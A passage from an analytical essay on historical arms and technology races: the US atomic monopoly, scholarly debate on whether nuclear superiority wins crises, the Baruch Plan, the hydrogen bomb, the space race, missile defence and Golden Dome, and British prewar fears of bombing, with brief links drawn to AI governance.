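James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945, he pressed for more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years Communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and finally Czechoslovakia. The United States never threatened to use the bomb over any of these countries, so their fate is little evidence of how an open threat would have worked. But it shows that merely having the bomb was not enough to get Stalin to loosen his hold on them.

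Iran looks more like a success. In March 1946 Stalin kept troops in the north of the country past the agreed departure date, then withdrew them by May under American and United Nations pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent an ultimatum, but no record of one has turned up. Iran's prime minister had also given Stalin another reason to leave by promising him an oil concession, which Iran's parliament rejected the next year, once the troops were gone.

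In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain in July, and newspapers took them for atomic bombers, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Western aircraft flew in enough food and coal to sustain the city. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, having gained almost nothing from it.

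Downes and Glaser class the American signal over Berlin as deterrence. If it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from attacking the airlift, it may have worked, since Soviet pilots harassed the transports but did not try to shoot them down. However, shooting them down would have risked war with the United States even without the bomb, and the monopoly had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. The blockade ended mainly because of the airlift.

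Winston Churchill claimed in March 1949 that without the bomb, Europe would already have become Communist and London would have been bombarded. The Soviet army was stronger than anything facing it in Europe. But the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war, and by its own figures it cut its forces from over 11 million in 1945 to under 3 million in 1948. A 1946 Soviet plan for the troops in Germany, which Moscow published in 1989, was defensive. This is weak evidence, because Moscow chose which plan to publish, but there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union intended an attack that the bomb could have prevented. At most, the bomb probably made a cautious Stalin more cautious. In early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, he did approve North Korea's plan to invade the South, though the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from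 Korea had also improved its chances of success.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists have looked for a general answer in the crises of later decades. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) starts from brinkmanship, in which two states keep raising the risk of nuclear war until one backs down. In a simple version, a state stays in as long as the probability of war multiplied by the damage it would suffer is less than the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each state, and war would do 100 in damage to one and 200 to the other. The first can tolerate a 10 percent risk of war and the second only 5 percent. A larger arsenal should therefore help a state prevail if it means the state would suffer less damage than its rival.

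Kroenig tested whether having more warheads helps a state get what it wants, using 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. Each side's result against each opponent was counted separately, which gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads got what it wanted a little over half the time, compared with about 15 percent of the time for the side with fewer.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded the opposite, that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. They can destroy a disputed province but can't occupy it, and few demands are worth the backlash that using them would bring. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, tested the argument on 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did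 not have to use force.

| Success rate of threats | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger has the bomb, whatever the target has** | 20% | 32% |
| **Challenger has the bomb and the target does not** | 16% | 33% |
| **Challenger has the bomb, adjusted for other factors** | 29% | 41% |
| **Target has no bomb, adjusted for other factors** | 24% | 40% |

The bomb seems to have given no detectable help. The 12-point gap in the third row is not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that the bomb made threats less effective.

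The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig drew his cases from a database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of those crises contain no coercive threat. The database lists the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. Studies using such data often treat the 1991 Gulf War as a win for the United States, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat because Iraq left Kuwait only when an army drove it out. They also compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, whereas Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other.

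The success rates that Sechser and Fuhrmann report also have a weakness, because states choose what to demand. A state that asks for fishing rights and gets them half the time might build a bomb, start asking for provinces and still succeed half the time. Its success rate would be the same, but it would be getting much more. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this and found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands were over territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. That is reassuring, but the category is crude because it groups a border outpost with half a country. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley raises another problem, that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

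Downes and Glaser point out that most of these cases involve no nuclear threat. They found a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 percent of Kroenig's cases. They count only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to compel a rival, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threats against Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat against China in 1969. The published version of their study, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), separates crises that states enter knowing the risk from those in which the nuclear threat comes as a surprise. A state that knowingly stays in a crisis has already taken its rival's arsenal into account, so the arsenal no longer predicts who will win. A surprised state is more likely to give in because it has not yet taken the arsenal into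 account.

The bomb surprised Japan in 1945 but not Stalin, whose spies had reported on it for years. Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics add little more about the monopoly, because they leave out demands between states already at war, which excludes Japan, and because their list of failed threats by nuclear states has no American entry before 1964.

### Preventive war

Threats achieved little, but the United States could also have exploited its monopoly by attacking before the monopoly ended. This would have been a preventive war, one started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a realistic United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless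 it accepted international control of atomic energy.

Truman's government rejected preventive war even after the Soviet atomic test. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in August 1950 for Americans to become "aggressors for peace", the administration disowned the speech. The air force then suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

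He also had practical reasons to refuse. NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It also doubted that an attack would make the Soviet Union surrender, and expected Soviet forces to be able to overrun most of Eurasia in response, which matched the Harmon report's conclusions. Intelligence was poor as well. A later plan, Offtackle, had 123 target areas, and at one point the air force could strike only 60 of them without sending reconnaissance aircraft first. The United States had the fewest bombs in the years when it was safest from atomic retaliation, and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of its own by the time the American stockpile reached the hundreds.

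### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up the monopoly. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. In March, American advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report argued that inspectors alone could not stop a government from diverting material out of its own plants. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safer work to national governments. Since no state would have a legitimate reason to mine uranium, the discovery of a secret mine would itself be a warning. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have time to respond.

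Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Control would come in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after an adequate system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The veto would stay. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

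*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sets out competing explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the terms, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of making American dominance permanent. A third possibility is that no terms would have worked, because Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and would not have let foreigners run plants inside the Soviet Union.

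Even good terms would have had to settle which side would act first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The United States would have kept its know-how under either plan, so it could have rebuilt its arsenal first if the agreement broke down. Fairer terms might have tested Stalin's intentions better, but he seems unlikely to have accepted them while he had no bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the superpowers later agreed on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, once each could devastate the other.

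People who study how to govern AI have taken a new interest in the episode. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Toby Ord, for instance, notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Secrecy can also reveal that a project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, inferred that the research had become military, and warned Stalin.

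Other works treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments could track. The comparison has limits, since chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and someone who steals a trained AI model can copy it. AI also has many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments of its dangers. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the Baruch Plan, though we cannot tell from one failed negotiation which of its faults caused it to fail.

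### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the monopoly, and some American scientists and officials wanted to regain the lead with a hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like.

The government's scientific advisers on atomic energy, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. No one yet had a working design, and the tritium it seemed to need would have to be made in reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium for fission bombs. Six of the eight thought the United States should never build the weapon, because its only real use would be to kill civilians on a vast scale. If the Soviet Union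 built one, they argued, a large stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they made American restraint depend on what other countries did. They proposed asking those countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought existing methods could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

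The Joint Chiefs argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked his three main advisers on the question whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses separate fusion fuel.

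On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a two-stage hydrogen device with a yield of about 10 megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed around 80 tons and needed refrigeration equipment, so no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet test of August 1953 yielded only about 0.4 megatons and used a simpler design whose yield could not be increased much, but the device was compact enough to be made into a bomb. In November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a two-stage hydrogen bomb. The American lead was therefore about three years if measured between two-stage tests, but much shorter if the 1953 device counts.

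Soviet scientists had been working on fusion weapons since the 1940s, so Truman did not start their programme. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. A promise not to do research would therefore probably have failed. The Fermi–Rabi proposal was stronger, because a ban on tests would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, and no one could rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it. Waiting would also have done the United States little harm. It had 841 bombs by 1952, according to the Department of Energy, and that November it tested a fission bomb of about half a megaton, enough to destroy most of a large city. Stalin might well have refused a test ban, but the United States did not offer one before its own fusion test.

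### Safer for how long?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb just over four years before the Soviet Union did. Its advantage in usable weapons lasted longer, because in 1950 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. The bomb probably helped end the war with Japan, but there is no clear case in which the monopoly made the Soviet Union give something up.

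Whether building the bomb made the United States safer depends on what would have happened otherwise. In 1945 no enemy could destroy American cities, but a decade later the Soviet Union was acquiring the weapons and aircraft to do it. Hiroshima sped this up by turning a modest Soviet research project into a national priority. But physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and the Soviet Union had begun its project during the war. If the United States had never built the bomb, it might have gained some years of safety and then faced a Soviet monopoly.

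## Was the space race a contest for military superiority?

By the mid-1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and wanted rockets that could deliver them to another continent. The same rockets could put satellites into orbit, so the superpowers competed over long-range missiles, military satellites, and crewed spaceflight at the same time. Missiles and satellites had obvious military uses. Crewed flight attracted far more attention, but both governments valued it mainly for prestige.

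### Rockets built for warheads

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, in August 1957. On 4 October it used another R-7 to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later it launched a second, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. The R-7 could lift so much because its designers had expected it to carry a very heavy hydrogen warhead. American engineers had lighter warheads and built smaller missiles, so the Soviet Union led in lifting power partly because its warhead design was less advanced.

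The United States might have launched a satellite first. In June 1956 a White House memorandum recorded an estimate that the Army's rocket team, led by the German engineer Wernher von Braun, could have one ready by January 1957. President Eisenhower's administration had given the job to the Navy's Vanguard rocket, partly because Vanguard did not come from a weapons programme. Dwayne Day, in *Invitation to Struggle*, links this choice to a secret report of February 1955. An aircraft that crosses another country without permission breaks international law, but no one had settled whether a satellite would. The report proposed launching a small scientific satellite to establish a right of passage that spy satellites could use later. Sputnik established that right instead, when it flew over many countries and none objected.

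The R-7 was a poor weapon. Crews needed hours to prepare it, its launch sites were large and exposed, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. By the end of 1962 the United States had Minuteman missiles in underground silos and Polaris missiles hidden in submarines. Because Minuteman used solid fuel, it could be stored ready to launch within minutes. The Soviet Union could therefore lead in space while falling behind in missiles.

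### The response to Sputnik

American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite, but the public alarm surprised Eisenhower. The alarm grew on 6 December 1957, when a Vanguard rocket blew up on its launch pad on live television. Von Braun's team put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958. Eisenhower told officials not to discuss whether they could have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union, because he did not want the satellite program to look like a race.

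The armed services produced competing plans for space. To control them, Eisenhower put military space projects under a new Pentagon office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), in February 1958. He gave the most urgent spy satellite to the CIA. At first he thought a separate civilian agency would duplicate the Pentagon's work, but Vice President Richard Nixon argued that it would do more for America's standing in the world. Congress created NASA that summer, with the old aeronautics committee, NACA, as its core.

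The armed services got most of their satellite projects back from ARPA in 1959. But von Braun's team and its giant new rocket, Saturn, went to NASA, a civilian agency, partly because officials saw no military need for anything so large. Rockets of the Saturn family later took Americans to the Moon.

Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Some changes in schools had other causes. According to Astronomy magazine, much of school physics explained how household appliances worked, and scientists wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data instead. Physicists had begun writing a new course in 1956, so Sputnik sped up a reform already under way.

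### Choosing the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, just after an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme that promised dramatic results and "in which we could win".

Johnson (1961) replied on 28 April, in *Evaluation of Space Program*, that other countries would side with the power they expected to lead the world, and that they increasingly judged this by feats in space. He thought the United States could conceivably be first to land people on the Moon, by 1966 or 1967. Von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, thought the chance of being first was excellent. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so both countries would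 have to build a new one. Kennedy's advisers had picked a goal distant enough to make the Soviet lead nearly worthless, much as Fisher's *Dreadnought* had devalued Britain's lead in older battleships.

James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, recommended going to the Moon for prestige in a report of 8 May, which NASA's document collection *Exploring the Unknown* reproduces. They said such projects might affect military strength "only indirectly if at all", but added that large rockets might one day matter militarily and asked for $62 million for the Pentagon to develop some. They wrote that the United States was ahead in military and scientific uses of space and had better commercial prospects, while the Soviet Union led in spectacular flights and in the large rockets they required. Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a national goal on 25 May.

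Kennedy was blunter in private. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records him arguing with Webb in November 1962 over whether to spend about $440 million more to avoid a schedule delay of about six months. Webb wanted the United States to lead in all of space science and technology, and would not call the Moon landing NASA's top priority. Kennedy insisted that it was, because the programme was "in a sense a race". He said he was "not that interested in space", and that only the hope of beating the Soviet Union could justify spending so much so fast.

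Kennedy also mentioned "defense implications" during the meeting, without saying what they were. Webb suggested that the president might have had less success in the Cuban missile crisis a month earlier if John Glenn's orbital flight that February had not shown what American technology could do. But the United States already had far more missiles than the Soviet Union and controlled the sea around Cuba, so Glenn's flight probably made little difference. In September 1963 Kennedy told Webb that they needed to find a military use for the space programme, or it would look "like a stunt", according to a recording described by the JFK Library (2011). That month he also proposed a joint expedition to the Moon with the Soviet Union.

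Joslyn Barnhart, whose 2022 work Hatz reviews, uses the space race to show how prestige can drive technological competition between states, and suggests that it may also drive the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. Two rivals cannot both have the prestige of being first, just as they cannot both have military superiority. But once one side has landed on the Moon, the other gains much less by following, whereas a state that falls behind in missiles still has a reason to catch up.

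### Apollo's cost and what it returned

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4 percent of federal spending. At the peak its contractors employed about 377,000 people. Webb first told Congress that the lunar programme would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion, then told Kennedy in 1962 that it would cost less than $20 billion. The programme cost about $25 billion. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, two and a half years after a fire on the ground killed three astronauts.

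The Soviet Union did not approve a crewed landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Its leading designers quarrelled over fuels and ran competing projects, and the most important of them, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage. Engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground, so they found its faults in flight. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and one destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before the American landing. The government abandoned the programme in the 1970s and denied for years that it had been racing.

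It is hard to tell how much economic growth Apollo caused, although supporters of government research often describe it as an economic success. NASA gave contracts to industries and places that were already strong and might have grown anyway. To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in those technologies. Using data from 1947 to 1992, they compared the growth of these industries with that of others before and after the race began. The two groups had followed similar trends before the race, which makes it more likely that the race caused the later difference.

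Researchers found that space spending increased output, employment and investment in the industries that received it. Each extra dollar paid to contractors added about $1.60 to local manufacturing output, measured by value added. Other kinds of government spending have a similar effect. The researchers found no sign that new technology spread to neighbouring firms and made them more productive.

The 2023 draft called the economic effects "meaningful", but the published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), calls them "only modest". The study may have missed some benefits because it covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and at its own research centres. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real, but the study did not measure them.

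### Crews without a mission

The US Air Force wanted its own people in space. Its main project was Dyna-Soar, a small winged craft that would launch on a rocket and glide back to a runway with a pilot at the controls. The Air Force hoped to use it for bombing and reconnaissance. In April 1960 it also produced a secret study of an underground Moon base that might later become a "Lunar Based Earth Bombardment System". A warhead fired from the Moon would probably take days to reach the Soviet Union, while one fired from a silo in North Dakota could get there in half an hour.

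McNamara cancelled Dyna-Soar in December 1963, before it had flown. The government had spent about $400 million on it. He replaced it with the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small station from which two officers would photograph the Soviet Union with a powerful camera. The Nixon administration cancelled the laboratory in June 1969, after it had cost about $1.5 billion, because uncrewed satellites could do the job more cheaply.

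The Soviet Union went further and flew crewed military stations in the 1970s, one fitted with a cannon, before giving them up too. Day concludes that the US Air Force spent more than a decade looking for a cost-effective reason to put people in orbit and never found one. A person in a spacecraft needs air, water and a safe way home, which take up weight that designers could use for a better camera.

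### Why satellites steadied the rivalry

The CIA's spy satellite, CORONA, returned its first film in August 1960, in a parachuting capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than four years of U-2 spy plane flights. Within about a year, satellite photographs had helped show that the "missile gap" Americans feared did not exist. The Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites in 1962, and in 1963 it stopped demanding a ban on spying from space.

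Satellite photographs can reduce errors like the one Huntington found, in which France and Germany each overestimated the other's army in 1914. If a state can count its rival's missiles, it does not have to prepare for the largest number its rival might have. Satellites also let each side check arms agreements without sending inspectors into the other's territory, which Stalin had been unwilling to allow. From about 1970, American satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch and warn of an attack, so the Soviet Union could not count on destroying American bombers on the ground.

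But satellite photographs also helped with targeting. American planners had struggled to locate Soviet targets in the late 1940s, and CORONA gave them much better maps. This would have made a surprise attack more tempting if Soviet missiles had stayed few and exposed. Satellites did more to stabilize the rivalry once both sides had missiles in hardened silos and submarines, because neither side could then destroy all of the other's weapons, even if it knew where some of them were.

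### What the two sides agreed to give up

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the Moon. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and planets. It allows spy satellites, missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, and conventional weapons in orbit. The superpowers gave up little by signing. As American officials had noted in 1955, a bomb released from a satellite would keep orbiting beside it. To hit a city, the bomb would need its own rocket to slow it down, and would usually have to wait until its orbit passed near the target. A missile on the ground is quicker and easier to control.

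The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, which both the United States and the Soviet Union were building. It allowed each country two defence sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned missile defences based in space.

A treaty against defence can make sense because a missile shield can help an attacker. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still launch 100 in return, which might be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker has a shield that can stop 100 missiles, it no longer has to fear retaliation. The same shield would be nearly useless against a full attack by 1,000 missiles. The rival can restore its deterrent by building more missiles, so the shield sets off a race. This is an unusual form of the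 security dilemma, because protecting one's own people threatens the other side more than some offensive weapons do.

The treaty relied on spy satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. That promise gave the satellites the kind of protection Eisenhower's advisers had maneuvered to secure.

### The shield returns

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers and orbiting interceptors that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Its goal was close to the perfect defence, or absolute capability, that Huntington had been wary of.

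Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze set two conditions for deploying such a system. It had to survive a direct attack, and expanding it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome the expansion. The second condition is almost the same as Jervis's test of whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of offense.

Interceptors in orbit have trouble passing this test. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, but a missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes. At any moment, most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the world. Suppose it takes 1,000 interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach of a launch site. If the rival builds nine more missiles at the same site and fires all ten together, the defender needs about 10,000. The defender's costs fall if launching satellites becomes very cheap, as it has begun to,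 but the defender still has to buy about 1,000 interceptors for each missile the rival adds there.

By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but it never deployed the missile shield. Some of SDI's supporters credit it with forcing the Soviet Union to make concessions. But at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, it helped prevent a deal on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, because Reagan would not confine the programme to laboratories. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles. He may have wanted to end an expensive rivalry that SDI could make worse, but he was evidently no longer frightened enough of the programme to hold out for restrictions on it.

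The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. By then American forces relied on satellites to navigate, communicate and find targets, which made them worth attacking. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, and Russia did the same in 2021. The US Space Force, founded in 2019, now plans for "space superiority", which means being able to use space when and where it needs to while stopping an enemy from doing so. This aim is more modest than Reagan's because it can be limited to a particular time and place, but it treats space as somewhere to fight.

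Golden Dome revived the larger ambition when President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks by any enemy, including powers as strong as Russia and China. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, gave a narrower priority of stopping a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he expects to link existing defences by 2028 and add new technologies by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

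Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would carry out Trump's order in full. The estimates differ partly because the CBO's covers a longer period and partly because the two systems would do different things. The CBO could not resolve the difference because the Pentagon refused to brief it on the design.

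In July 2025 Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence on top of the regular budget, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in space. For 2027 Trump asked for about $18 billion more for Golden Dome through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without votes from the other party. By September the Senate's majority leader thought this unlikely. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a draft bill that instead puts $9.4 billion for the programme into the regular budget. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Republican-led committee thought relying on reconciliation threatened the programme's success. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that senior senators were also questioning whether the shield would work.

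### Who led, and what it was worth

The Soviet Union achieved most of the famous early firsts, but its leads were short.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-range ICBM test** | August 1957 | November 1958 | Soviet, 15 months |
| **Satellite in orbit** | October 1957 | January 1958 | Soviet, 4 months |
| **Photographs from a spy satellite** | 1962 | August 1960 | American, nearly 2 years |
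| **Person in orbit** | April 1961 | February 1962 | Soviet, 10 months |
| **People on the Moon** | Never | July 1969 | American, never matched |

Of the contests in the space race, the race to land on the Moon produced the longest lead but had the least military value. The landing impressed people around the world, but there is no known case of it making a rival give a concession.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to turn his early lead into concessions. In November 1958, a year after Sputnik, he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and over the next few years he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Western powers stayed in West Berlin, and his boasts encouraged the United States to build more missiles, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

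Spy satellites probably made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. Long-range missiles made them less safe, because a nuclear attack could now arrive in about thirty minutes instead of hours. The effect of missile defence is harder to judge, since it might stop a small attack but also push larger rivals to build more weapons. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target. He said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

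## How accurate were the fears that justified the spending?

Khrushchev could boast about missiles he did not have because Americans had no reliable way to count them. A government in a race usually has to decide how much to spend before it knows what its rival has. Historians can now check those guesses against archives that opened decades later. Some of the largest build-ups followed estimates that were about ten times too high or more, but governments also failed to anticipate real threats.

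### The knock-out blow

In the 1930s British leaders feared that Germany would open a war with a "knock-out blow", a bombing attack on London so heavy that Britain would have to give in. Officials forecast casualties by multiplying the tons of bombs Germany might drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, had put casualties at 50 per ton. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Britain's official history of its wartime social services, traces this figure to the 18 German aeroplane raids on London in 1917–18, which caused 121 casualties per ton by day and 52 by night. The ratio for Britain as a whole was only 16.

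The forecast bomb tonnage grew as Germany rearmed, from 150 tons a day in 1934 to 644 in 1937. For the 1937 figure, the Air Staff assumed that by April 1939 Germany would have 1,710 bombers, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for bombers that Germany would send against France, and more for bad weather, breakdowns and British defences. Also in 1937, the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that an attack might last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, according to the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. That is roughly the number of casualties from 600 tons a day for sixty days, at fifty casualties a ton. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

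Two later parts of the history, *Arithmetic of Stress* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, give the actual figures.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilians killed** | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| **Casualties per ton of bombs** | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20, in night raids on large cities |
| **Bombs dropped on London by aircraft** | Nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than that in the whole war |
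| **Houses destroyed or beyond repair** | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The actual casualty rate was close to sixteen. The planners had a more accurate number in their own records but chose the London one. The forecast may also have reduced casualties, because it led the government to evacuate children and provide shelters. Officials calculated how much timber they would need for coffins but gave little thought to survivors. Each ton of bombs damaged more houses than they had expected, and by June 1941 the raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless.

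British leaders also misjudged the size of the German air force, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that it was as strong as the RAF. The German force had 584 operational aircraft the previous December, while the RAF had at least 3,000 including reserves, according to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter from a history of the RAF in the war. The Air Staff correctly thought Britain was still well ahead, but the Cabinet believed Hitler and ordered a faster expansion than the Air Staff wanted.

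Germany did overtake Britain. When war began in September 1939, the RAF had 1,476 first-line aircraft at home. *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939* (Overy, 1984) puts the German total at 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft. That is slightly more than the 2,520 the Air Staff had forecast in 1937 and far fewer than the 4,300 Winston Churchill's biographer claimed.

By 1937 the Air Staff had a roughly accurate count of German aircraft, and its larger mistake was overestimating the damage they could do to Britain. Many German air officers believed in strategic bombing, but Germany expected to be fighting on land from the first day of any war. Its plans for 1938 and 1939 therefore tied the air force closely to the army, as Murray explains in *The Luftwaffe*. In August 1938 only 49 percent of Germany's bombers were ready to fly, and it had 378 fully trained bomber crews out of an authorized 1,409.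 General Felmy, whose air fleet would have attacked Britain, warned his superiors that September that he lacked the means for a war of destruction against England.

In the same month, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his Cabinet that as he flew up the Thames on his way home from a meeting with Hitler, he had imagined a German bomber following the same course. A few days later, at Munich, he agreed to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia. Grimwood, in *Aftermath of Munich*, counts the fear of bombing among Chamberlain's reasons. Murray thinks it was probably not decisive, because many leading appeasers believed by then that Britain and France could win a war, but dreaded another one like the First World War.

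Spending on the RAF rose from £17.2 million in 1934 to an estimated £123.5 million in 1938, according to Hansard (1938), the parliamentary record. Much of this money was well spent, since it helped pay for the fighters and radar that defended Britain in 1940. But the fear of bombing also made the army the lowest priority for funding. Grimwood suggests that if Britain had sent a substantial army to France, the campaign there might have lasted longer or even ended in victory.

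### The German atomic bomb

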